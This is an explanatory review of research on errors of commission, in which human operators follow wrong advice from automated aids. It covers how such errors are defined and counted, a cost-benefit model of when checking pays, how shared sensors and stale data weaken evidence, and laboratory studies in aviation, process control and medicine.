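# Errors of commission in human-machine teaming: whether access to underlying system information helps people reject wrong automated advice

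## What an error of commission is and what information lies behind automated advice

In research on automation, an error of commission is the mistake of acting on a machine's wrong advice. A pilot makes one by shutting down a healthy engine because an electronic checklist wrongly identified it as on fire. A doctor makes one by prescribing an unsuitable drug because the prescribing software recommended it. In both cases, the person and the machine share a task and form a human-machine team. The machine gathers and processes information, then gives automated advice, which may be a diagnosis, a warning or a recommended action. The person, called the operator, decides whether to act on it.

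People use such aids because most are right most of the time. This reliability also makes their failures hard to catch, because wrong advice looks the same on the screen as right advice. An operator who sees only the advice has little to judge it by except general knowledge and the aid's past record. Designers can change this by also showing the information behind the advice, such as the readings it came from or the steps that led to it. Whether operators then accept wrong advice less often is an empirical question, and the answer depends to a surprising degree on how researchers define and count errors.

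### Commission, omission, bias and complacency

The term "error of commission", as used here, comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center and Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago studied how pilots and students used computer aids in simulated flight. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) argued that a person and an aid should make a high-performing team, but that the aid often cuts short the way even experienced people make decisions. They called this problem automation bias, in which people use automated advice as a substitute for seeking and weighing information. It can lead to errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and errors of commission, in which the operator follows wrong advice.

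The original definition of an error of commission required contrary evidence to be available, a condition that later writers often drop. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka says people commit the error when they follow a directive without verifying it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a thesis on family doctors and prescribing software, counts any incorrect advice that a user erroneously follows. This broader definition better suits a question about access to information. Under Skitka's definition, an operator with no access to contrary evidence could not make an error of commission, so a display that hid all such evidence would appear to prevent these errors entirely.

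The condition does matter for blame. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, keep it as a test of bias. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may be biased only if the instruments show visible discrepancies. They count information as accessible only if an operator with the expertise the role requires, making their best mental effort, could recognise it as contradictory. A reading that workload or poor design puts practically out of reach does not count, even if it exists somewhere in the system. On this view, a better display helps people avoid errors and also makes some errors avoidable that would otherwise have been blameless.

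Complacency, a related idea, means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Researchers disagree about how to distinguish it from automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish them by how the machine fails, with incorrect advice triggering automation bias and missing advice revealing complacency. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, look instead at what the operator did. Someone who follows advice without cross-checking it behaves much like a complacent monitor, whereas someone who has the contradictory information and still follows the aid shows a decision bias in the strict sense. Jovchevski and colleagues call these weak and strong automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human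 use of automation*, combine complacency and automation bias in a single model centred on attention.

The distinction Manzey and colleagues draw is more useful for designing displays. A display can make checking easier, but it may do little for an operator who has already checked and still prefers the automated advice. The distinction also shows why we cannot infer the cause of errors from their number. Suppose an aid fails once in ten thousand recommendations and the operator checks one in ten. That may well be all the checking such a reliable aid requires, but the operator will still eventually follow a wrong recommendation without having been complacent.

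### Four outcomes and how to count them

Automated advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can accept or reject it. The two good outcomes are accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is an error of commission, or wrongful acceptance, while rejecting right advice is a wrongful rejection, which Goddard calls an error of dismissal. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of hiring software, uses older terms for the general tendencies, with misuse meaning relying on automation too much and disuse meaning relying on it too little.

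The commission error rate is the share of the aid's wrong recommendations that the operator accepts. Overall accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, an aid might give 100 pieces of advice, 90 right and 10 wrong, to an operator who works first with an old display and then with a new one that shows more of the information behind the advice.

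| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 88 | 80 |
| Right advice rejected | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 4 | 8 |
| Commission error rate | 6 of 10 = 60% | 2 of 10 = 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 88 + 4 = 92% | 80 + 8 = 88% |

The new display cuts errors of commission by two thirds but makes the team less accurate. These figures assume that rejecting wrong advice leads to the right action, which is true when the only choice is to close a valve or leave it open. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis can still settle on another wrong one. Which display is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If one error of commission does as much harm as *k* wrongful rejections, the total harm, measured in wrongful rejections, is 6*k* + 2 with the old display and 2*k* + 10 with the new one, so the new display is better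 when *k* is greater than 2. An operator who accepted all advice without reading it would be 90% accurate, better than the careful operator with the new display, but would have a commission error rate of 100%.

When an aid is mostly right, accuracy mostly measures the aid. A study that reports only accuracy can therefore miss the effect it was designed to find, so results from trials with wrong advice need to be reported separately. In Skitka's study, students with an aid got an average of 88.67 of 100 simulated flight events right, compared with 83.68 for students without one, but the aided students followed the aid on an average of 3.92 of the 6 occasions when its directive was wrong.

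A recent study of health workers gives all four counts. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to judge 21 written patient cases each, with an AI recommendation attached to every case. The participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, a commission error rate of 50%, and rejected 112 of 680 right ones, or 16%. The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections; leaving them out would raise the 50% a little, to 54% at most. Overall accuracy works out at 66%. But the aid in this study was wrong more than half the time. Had the same people accepted and rejected at the same rates with an aid that was right nine times in ten, their accuracy would have come to about 80%, with no change at all in how well they spotted wrong advice.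 (They would probably have trusted a better aid more, which is a further reason to distrust the single number.)

Even the commission error rate can overstate the effect of wrong advice, because people also make mistakes without help. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from a computer might have reached the same diagnosis alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study from 2026, accounts for this in its safety analysis, which covers only the consultations in which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The software also produced suggestions in the background for doctors who worked unassisted, and the researchers counted how often those doctors arrived at the same wrong answer on their own. The difference between the two groups measures how much the advice itself added to the error rate.

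Researchers can also isolate the effect of advice by recording each person's judgement before they see it. In a negative consultation, someone drops a correct first judgement for wrong advice. Later researchers credit this measure to Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's (2011) systematic review, *Automation bias*. In her thesis, Goddard had 26 family doctors write prescriptions for 20 invented patients, see the software's advice and then change their answers if they wished. Across the 520 cases, the share of correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. Advice improved the decision in 13.1% of cases, but in 5.2% a correct prescription became incorrect.

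That 5.2% can't be compared directly with a commission error rate of 50%, because the denominators differ. It amounts to about 27 of 520 cases. The software gave wrong advice in only 30% of cases, or about 156, and if all the harmful switches happened there, the rate among them was 17%. A doctor can make a harmful switch only if their first answer was correct. If correct first answers were as common among the wrong-advice cases as elsewhere, there were about 79 opportunities, and the doctors switched in roughly a third of them (34%).

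Similar caution applies to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), which asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI estimates beside them. It reports a negative consultation rate of 7%, close to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, there were 38 negative consultations in 560 assisted estimates, compared with 29 cases in which the experts dropped a wrong estimate for a better one from the AI. Some of those changes may not be due to the advice, since experts do not always give the same answer when they judge the same image two weeks apart.

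A change from a right decision to a wrong one is an error of commission only if the person followed wrong advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of doctors looking for early cancer in the oesophagus, classifies each decision by the first judgement, the final judgement and whether the AI was right. Some examiners, experts more often than novices, abandoned a correct first decision even though the AI's suggestion was also correct. A count that compared only first and final decisions would have wrongly attributed these errors to bad advice.

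When the answer is a number, researchers also use the weight of advice, (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*), where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. A pathologist who starts at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and ends at 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite a typical weight of about 0.3 for human judges in general and 0.54 for family doctors assessing cancer risk with an AI. The weight measures how far advice moves people's estimates but not whether it moves them in the right direction, so it bears on errors of commission only when a study calculates it for wrong advice alone.

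### What lies behind the advice: a fuel valve

Underlying system information is anything behind a piece of advice that the operator can inspect. It comes in several kinds, which work differently. Suppose an operator supervises an engine that draws fuel from a tank through a single line with a valve in it. An automated aid reports a leak in the line and advises closing the valve, because one flow sensor near the tank shows fuel leaving faster than the engine can burn it. The reading is false and the line is sound. If the operator closes the valve, they make an error of commission, and a healthy engine stops for lack of fuel. If the leak were real, leaving the valve open would be a wrongful rejection of the advice. If the aid failed to report a real leak because the sensor was stuck at a normal value, an operator who missed the leak as a result would make an error of omission.

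Raw data are the readings, images or records that the aid used, or could have used, to work out its advice. They include information the aid did not use, which can reveal errors that its own inputs do not. If the display adds only the flow reading, the operator sees the same high number that misled the aid, and the advice seems confirmed. A float gauge in the tank would show the fuel level falling at the ordinary rate, which could not happen if fuel were also pouring out of a line. Checking advice against other information before acting on it is called verification. The float gauge makes verification possible here, but it still takes time. Manzey and colleagues built a simulated life-support plant with leaking valves and faulty sensors, in which operators could click to open tank readings, flow meters and history graphs for ten seconds each. Verifying most diagnoses took two to four such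 readings, while other tasks competed for the operator's attention.

Suppose the control panel also shows the fuel remaining, and that figure is dropping fast, which seems to support the leak warning. The panel calculates the figure by subtracting the measured flow from the amount loaded at the start, so a fault in the flow sensor makes this figure wrong too. This is a system dependency, a link through which a fault in one part affects another part that relies on its output. A display of dependencies would trace both the advice and the fuel figure to the same sensor, and show that the float gauge is not connected to it. Without that display, the operator may mistake the effects of one faulty sensor for two independent pieces of evidence.

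Data provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, when it was collected and how it was processed. For the flow reading, it might show that the sensor's signal dropped out just after the engine started, when flow briefly surges, and that the software has repeated the last value ever since. The operator would then know that the reading is out of date and no longer supports the advice. This would not prove that the line is intact, so a careful operator would still check the float gauge.

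The aid's reasoning would be roughly that flow has exceeded the engine's maximum consumption for more than five seconds, that a leak would explain this, and that the procedure for a leak is to close the valve. Each step is sensible, but the flow reading is wrong, and studying the steps would not reveal that. The operator can notice that the aid never used the tank gauge, which is a good reason to check it. Researchers use the term transparency for displays like this, which show an automated system's reasoning, the facts it used, or its expected results and uncertainty.

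Stated confidence, the last of these, is the easiest information to add and the least informative. Suppose the aid puts the chance of a leak at 95%. If its figures are well calibrated, about one in twenty such warnings is false, but the operator can't tell from the number whether this is one of them. The fuel-valve case has a worse problem. If the confidence calculation assumes a working sensor, the aid will still give 95% when a failed sensor has made its advice wrong.

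## Why access to information should help, and where it can fail

An operator can follow wrong automated advice to close a fuel valve even when the control panel shows that a flow reading is out of date. To avoid the error, the operator must open the information, attend to it, understand it, weigh it against the advice and act on the result. Access to underlying system information helps only if the operator completes all of these steps, so a failure at any step can explain why a good display sometimes makes no difference.

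### From display to action

In the false leak warning example, the float gauge might be on a second page of the control panel. To open the information, the operator has to switch to that page while a radio call waits. They then have to attend to the number, since people can look straight at a reading and fail to take it in. To understand it, they have to know that a tank feeding a leaking line would not drain at the ordinary rate. Next, they have to decide whether to believe the gauge or the flow sensor, which requires some idea of how often each fails. Finally, they have to leave the valve open while the alarm sounds, perhaps against a written procedure.

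If each of the five steps succeeds nine times in ten once the earlier ones have succeeded, all five succeed only 59% of the time. Different displays also help with different steps. Putting the tank reading next to the warning makes the reading easier to open, while a diagram of system dependencies mainly helps with the weighing step, and only if the operator looks at it.

Other researchers divide the process differently. McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, describe detecting, understanding and correcting an error. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review how people handle plausible but false answers from AI. They separate scepticism, verification and reliance, and distinguish trying to verify an answer from succeeding. Nearly all of the 18 studies in their review measured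 reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. If researchers measure only reliance and find that a display made no difference, they can't tell why. People may not have opened the information, or they may have read it and still preferred the advice, and a designer would need a different remedy in each case.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 article in *Human Factors*, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed earlier experiments and proposed a model in which attention is central. They found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. In their model, the operator's attitude to technology, the workload and the automation's record of reliability together influence how closely the operator attends to the automated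 task. An operator who relaxes may look at the raw data less often, or may look just as often but think less about what they see. This inattention has no visible consequence while the automation works, but it can lead to errors of omission or commission when the automation fails.

The model also includes feedback. Each time an operator skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one seems safer, whereas noticing a failure makes the operator more careful. With a reliable aid, operators can skip many checks without consequence and notice few failures. Access to raw data does not break this cycle by itself, because an operator who has stopped looking at the old instruments may not look at the new ones either. But the model doesn't establish how much checking is right, and some neglect may be sensible. To judge that, we need to compare the effort of a check with its benefit.

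### When checking pays

Suppose the advice is wrong with probability *e*. A check reveals the error with probability *d*, which saves the operator *L*, the loss from following wrong advice. Averaged over all the advice, this benefit is *e*·*d*·*L*. The advice is right with probability 1 − *e*, and in those cases a check can only do harm. With probability *f*, it leads the operator to reject right advice, at a loss of *M*, so the average harm is (1 − *e*)·*f*·*M*. The check itself costs *c* in time and effort, whatever it reveals. It therefore pays when

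*e*·*d*·*L* − (1 − *e*)·*f*·*M* > *c*

For example, suppose 6% of the advice is wrong and a check reveals 90% of the errors. Following wrong advice does 100 units of harm. The check also leads people to reject right advice 2% of the time, which does 20 units of harm each time. On average, a check then prevents 0.06 × 0.9 × 100 = 5.4 units of harm and causes 0.94 × 0.02 × 20, or about 0.4, for a net gain of about 5.0. The check is worth making if its own burden is 2 units, but not if it is 8. If it reveals only 30% of errors, the gain falls to about 1.4, and even a check with a burden of 2 is not worth making.

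The chain helps explain how *d* could fall that far. Deciding to check is only the first step, and *d* depends on the other four. Even if the information is decisive, *d* is only 0.32 when each of those four steps succeeds 75% of the time. For *d* to reach 0.9, each must succeed about 97% of the time. A display can also make checking almost effortless without making it useful. If the panel repeats the false flow reading beside the leak warning, both *c* and *d* are close to zero, and the small risk of misreading the panel makes the check slightly harmful on average.

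The inequality also shows why good operators stop checking good aids. With the first set of figures, a check that costs 2 is worthwhile only if more than about 2.7% of the advice is wrong. If the aid is wrong 1% of the time, checking everything wastes effort, but checking nothing means following every wrong recommendation. Underlying system information can help by showing which advice to check. Suppose such an aid gives 10,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and a provenance display marks 500 of the 10,000 as relying on old data. If 50 of those 500 are wrong, the error rate in the marked group is 10%. The gain from checking a marked recommendation is about 8.6, enough to justify even the check that costs 8. The gain from checking an unmarked one is about 0.1.

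Operators have to estimate *e* from experience, and they may also copy each other. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates agents who choose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. Their choice depends on how reliable they believe the AI is, and accepting unchecked answers becomes more attractive when their neighbours do it. The simulation assumes this social influence, so it isn't evidence of how strongly real operators affect each other. If operators do copy each other, seeing colleagues accept advice unchecked could counteract the effect of a display that only reduces *c*.

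### Testing the cost-benefit account

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of reasoning in five online studies with 731 participants. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the mistake. The researchers measured overreliance, which this report calls the commission error rate.

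The researchers predicted that the highlighted path would help most when the maze was hard to solve alone, because tracing a path would then save the most effort. It reduced errors of commission in the hardest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, and made no observable difference in the easy ones, as predicted. They also expected a reduction in the medium mazes but did not find one. They suggested afterwards that those mazes weren't hard enough. That may be right, but testing this explanation requires a separate measure of effort.

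The form of the explanation also mattered. When written directions ("left, up, right") replaced the highlighted path, participants accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighting, and about as many as with no explanation. The directions described the same path, but to check them participants had to match each word to a square in the maze. Another version turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but each saw only about three, and roughly 45 decisions are too few to show that such a display would always work. The result suggests that people rarely follow advice they know to be wrong, at least in a maze.

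Raising the reward for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced errors of commission. In the last study, the researchers measured how much pay participants would give up for an explanation. Participants valued the highlighted path more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more than the written directions, which supports the idea that people weigh effort against reward. But the first study found no reduction in errors from the highlighted path in easy or medium mazes, so people may pay for information because it saves them work, even if it doesn't help them reject wrong advice.

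A later experiment on stakes suggests the opposite. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group could earn a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50, had to be more accurate to keep it, and read that the disease was life-threatening. A larger *L* should make checking more worthwhile. The high-stakes group took longer to decide with the AI, but they accepted its wrong diagnoses more often. When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time under low stakes and 33% under high stakes, though this difference could be due to chance.

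The two results are compatible if effort helps only when people have a good way to check. This fits the inequality, in which *L* is multiplied by *d*. Participants in the maze study could trace the path and find a wall, whereas Johnson's participants had to look again at an ambiguous picture. Johnson suggests that people who could not confirm their own judgement may have deferred to the AI under pressure. Johnson's experiment was small, and it changed the money, the accuracy target and the description of the disease together, so it can't show which of these caused the effect. The result is still some evidence against the simple expectation that operators with more to lose will make fewer errors of commission.

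In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that an accurate account of the AI's reasoning often doesn't. For example, a person can quickly check a path drawn through a maze, but a list of the factors that most influenced a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend gives them no comparable way to check it. Fok and Weld classified 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the explanation made verification possible. The person and the AI together did better than either alone in all five comparisons where it did, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the AI's answer and stated confidence had worked as well without the explanation. These results fit the theory closely, but they were already public when Fok and Weld classified the studies, which makes them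 weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The comparisons also measure overall performance, so they bear only indirectly on errors of commission.

### Shared sensors and stale readings

To verify automated advice, people need evidence that could contradict it. How much of this evidence a second alarm adds depends on where its data come from. Suppose a fuel line has a 5% chance of a leak before any alarm sounds, and each alarm sounds in 90% of cases with a leak and 10% of cases without one. In 1,000 cases, 50 would have a leak, and an alarm would sound in 45 of them. It would also sound in 95 of the 950 cases without a leak. Of the 140 alarms, 45 would be real, so one alarm raises the chance of a leak from 5% to 32%.

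If a second alarm has its own sensor and its errors are independent of the first's, it sounds in about 40 of those 45 real cases but in fewer than 10 of the 95 false ones. When both sound, the chance of a leak rises to 81%. If both alarms process the same sensor's signal in the same way, the second sounds whenever the first does, so the chance stays at 32%.

| What the operator hears | Cases with a leak | Cases without a leak | Chance of a leak |
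|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Two alarms, independent sensors | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Two alarms, same sensor | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Two alarms, separate sensors with a shared power supply | 40.5 | 36.5 | 53% |

The last row assumes an intermediate case, in which faults in a shared power supply cause 30 of the 95 false alarms and always set off both sensors, while the other 65 arise independently. Two instruments can therefore look separate but share enough to make their agreement considerably weaker evidence. An operator who closes the valve only when a leak is more likely than not should close it after two independent alarms, but leave it open after two alarms from one sensor. Without a display of dependencies, the operator cannot tell these two situations apart. The display can also support correct advice, since an operator who learns that the alarms are independent has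 good reason to trust them.

Mistaking shared evidence for independent evidence also makes later checks less effective. Suppose the float gauge is as informative as an alarm, so that a normal reading is nine times as likely when the line is sound as when it is leaking. After two alarms from one sensor, a normal gauge reading should lower the chance of a leak from 32% to 5%. An operator who believes the alarms are independent starts from 81%, and the same reading lowers that only to 32%. This operator has checked the right information and understood it, but still trusts the warning too much.

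People can choose a check that relies on the same source as the advice. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with chatbots, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but overreliance remained. Some people checked an answer by asking the chatbot that had given it. A consistent second answer may rule out a random error, but it is weak evidence against an error that the chatbot makes every time. Experiments on provenance and dependency displays could test whether people discount such evidence when a display shows that both answers come from the same source.

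Old data weaken an alarm in much the same way, because they don't reflect the current state of the fuel line. Suppose the flow sensor's signal drops out in half of all cases, with or without a leak, and the software repeats the last value it received. Suppose also that this old value triggers the alarm half the time, whatever the line's current condition. In 1,000 cases, the alarm would then sound in 35 of the 50 with a leak and 285 of the 950 without one. The chance of a leak after an alarm would fall from 32% to 11%.

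A record of when the reading was taken lets the operator tell these alarms apart. If the reading is current, the chance of a leak is 32%. If the software has repeated an old value, the alarm adds no information and the chance remains 5%. An operator who cannot tell which it is has to assume an 11% chance in both cases, which is too low for a current reading and too high for an old one. A second alarm that repeats the same old value would also add no information.

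### How more information can do harm

One objection to showing all this is that operators already have too much to do. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under the conditions in which extra displays compete with other tasks. Reading a dependency diagram takes time, and a panel with twenty readings can hide the one that matters, which raises *c* and lowers *d*. Even operators who ignore the new information may have to search past it to find something else. A designer who adds a float gauge to the panel therefore has to weigh the extra time and effort it demands whenever the leak warning is right against its benefit when the warning is wrong.

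Easier-to-use information can also stop people from looking further. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model this problem mathematically in *Does AI Help or Harm?*. A person receives advice, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. The person interprets everything correctly and weighs the value of a better decision against the effort of gathering more information. Chen and colleagues judge the result only by the quality of the decision, because organisations often evaluate decisions separately from the effort behind them, which outsiders can rarely observe.

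Chen and colleagues give the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who might have a severe illness, a mild one or a condition that makes the treatment harmful. Without AI advice, the doctor would gather diagnostic information first. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip this step, even when the information would have led to better decisions on average. Chen and colleagues prove that advice cannot reduce the average quality of decisions in their model when there are only two possible states, such as leak or no leak. With three or more it can, because learning about one possibility may divert the person from investigating another. They also prove that making advice easier to interpret can lead to worse decisions, so a clearer display could do harm even if operators were perfectly rational. The proofs show only that such harm is possible, not how common it is,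 and they don't separate errors of commission from other errors.

Real operators may also trust advice more simply because information accompanies it. This would lower their own estimate of *e*, so they would check less. In the earlier example, the aid is wrong 6% of the time, and a check costing 2 brings a gain of about 5.0. If a detailed explanation persuades the operator that the aid is wrong only 2% of the time, the apparent gain falls to 1.4, which is less than the cost of the check, so they stop checking. The aid is still wrong 6% of the time, and the operator now follows errors that they would previously have caught.

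Research on chatbots suggests that this risk depends on what information the display adds. According to Blanchard and colleagues, explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas citing sources tends to reduce reliance on wrong ones. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, but adds that irrelevant sources or broken links would probably not help. The maze studies provide some evidence that explanations do not always create unearned trust, since errors of commission were about as common with written directions as with no explanation. Those participants had practised with the AI and had seen it make mistakes, which may have made them less easily persuaded.

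## Laboratory experiments in which the operator could check the raw data

Raw data are the simplest kind of underlying information to provide, because the operator can use them to work out the answer without the aid. Since the late 1990s, researchers have run experiments that pair wrong automated advice with information that plainly contradicts it. Participants usually knew that the aid could fail, yet they followed from about one in eight to three in four pieces of wrong advice. The experiments differ in how much effort it took to see the raw data. Some also recorded what participants opened, which helps show whether they didn't look at the data or looked but didn't act on what they saw.

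### Gauges on the same screen

In Skitka's first study for NASA, checking the automated advice was about as easy as it can be. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Throughout each flight, they used a joystick to keep a moving target centred. The same screen showed gauges, whose pointers sometimes moved into a red zone, and a map on which the aircraft passed waypoints. Each of these events required pressing a particular button. Half the students also had an automated aid, which announced events in one corner of the screen and named the button to press.

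Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. Skitka told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, and that the gauges and the map were always right. A student who noticed a conflict therefore had no reason to doubt which was correct. Even so, the aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, a commission error rate of 65%. Of the 39 students whose errors Skitka analysed, 38 followed at least one wrong instruction and 18 followed five or all six.

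Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, the unaided students missed an average of 0.18, compared with 2.44 for the aided students. This suggests that the gauges were easy enough to read in time. The unaided students had no advice to follow, so the study has no baseline for errors of commission.

On average, the aided students thought that 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain the result either. Students who thought more of the instructions were wrong followed fewer of the wrong ones (a correlation of −0.44), although Skitka's text describes the relationship the other way round. Sceptical students may have checked more, or checking more may have helped students notice mistakes. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges followed more of its wrong instructions.

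The students may also have had little reason to check the gauges. Glancing at them meant looking away from the target, and the students were taking part for course credit, so pressing a wrong button harmed nobody. In the checking inequality, both the effort of checking and the harm from a mistake were small. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the published version of the study as a warning about modern cockpits, but students who had practised the full task for ten minutes provide weak support for that conclusion.

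### Failing to look or failing to believe

Skitka did not record where the students looked, so it was unclear whether they never looked at the gauges or saw them and believed the aid instead. To distinguish these explanations, she wrote three scenarios that described both sources and stated how reliable each was. If people discount ordinary instruments that a computer contradicts, they should favour the computer even when they are told how reliable each source is.

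In the first scenario, 70 students imagined flying an airliner. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose between the computer and the gauges 18 times. The computer and the gauges were each described as right 50%, 80% or 90% of the time, and the nearest airport was either close or far away. Skitka scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students had no overall preference. They generally followed the more reliable source, however far away the airport was.

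Individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33. The gauges and the computer were equally reliable in 6 of the 18 choices. A student who followed the more reliable source in the other 12 and always chose the computer in ties would score exactly +0.33, while one who always chose the gauges in ties would score −0.33. The clusters may therefore mean that students favoured one source only when the two were equally reliable, rather than throughout.

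In the other two scenarios, students again had no overall preference for the computer, but they showed a different bias, favouring whichever source called for action. In one, 69 students imagined driving home at night when the car's computer and its gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating. In the other, 61 students supervised a nuclear reactor and had to decide whether to order an emergency shutdown. The computer reported the problem to half the students, and the gauges did for the other half. In the reactor scenario, students chose to shut down just over two thirds of the time, whichever source gave the warning. They favoured shutdown more strongly when failing to act could release radioactivity.

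In the flight study, the aid always recommended pressing a button, while the gauges generally implied doing nothing or pressing a different one. Some of the students' errors may therefore have come from a preference for acting over waiting that has nothing to do with computers.

Skitka concluded that people commit these errors because they fail to check, not because they discount what they find. The scenarios support only the narrower claim that people don't systematically prefer the computer when both sources are spelled out in words, with the odds stated, and there is no joystick to operate. The scenarios could not test whether a busy operator would take in what a gauge showed, because Skitka made sure every student understood both recommendations before choosing.

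### Opening the readings and missing the contradiction

Manzey and colleagues could observe checking more closely because their simulated life-support plant recorded which readings operators clicked open between seeing the aid's diagnosis and ordering a repair.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reported on 23 engineering students who each ran the plant for 100 minutes. The diagnostic aid diagnosed eleven faults correctly, failed to report two, and then misdiagnosed the last. Seventeen students (74%) ordered the wrong repair for that last fault. About 80% of those 17 had not opened all the readings they needed to test the diagnosis. The rest had opened all of them but still followed the aid.

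The students who missed the aid's wrong diagnosis had been skipping readings well before it appeared. During the first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, they opened 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for the students who later caught the error. This suggests that incomplete checking was the main reason students missed the error, though only six students caught it, and those who understood the plant better may also have been more willing to check.

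Manzey and colleagues found a different pattern in 2012. Their first experiment divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The second had an aid that only diagnosed faults, the third had one that also listed what to do, and the fourth had one that would carry out the repair once the student confirmed it. All the students had trained on the plant and passed a test on it. The researchers warned the aided students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row before a wrong one.

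Of the 42 aided students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, with between 36% and 50% doing so in each group. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The aid was still useful overall, because aided students got almost all of the 18 other faults right, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. Over all 19 faults, students averaged roughly 18.6 correct diagnoses with an aid and 17.3 without one.

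While the aid was working properly, the aided students opened an average of 93.5% of the readings needed to verify its diagnoses. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to refute it. Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while the others spent about as long as usual. The students who missed it seem to have checked the readings as a routine, without noticing that the numbers no longer fitted the diagnosis.

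Students skipped more of the necessary steps when checking was laborious, as the cost-benefit account predicts. For the simplest faults, which required two readings, they completed 97.6% of the necessary steps. For the hardest, which also required trying out interventions on the plant, they completed 91.1%. The students who skipped these interventions were mainly those with the most automated aid.

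Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 88 students using the most automated aid, to find out what people had taken in. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. Only 11 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. Of the other five, four could not correctly report what they had seen. The fifth knew that the evidence contradicted the aid but followed the aid anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

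| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Had checked incompletely | Had opened everything needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 | about 80% | about 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 (4 had not registered the evidence, 1 overrode it) |

An error of commission can therefore arise because the operator doesn't open the evidence, opens it but doesn't register it, or registers it but follows the aid anyway. People who speak of a bias towards machines usually mean the third cause, which accounted for one error in the only experiment that measured all three. Manzey and colleagues compare the second to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain sight because their attention is elsewhere.

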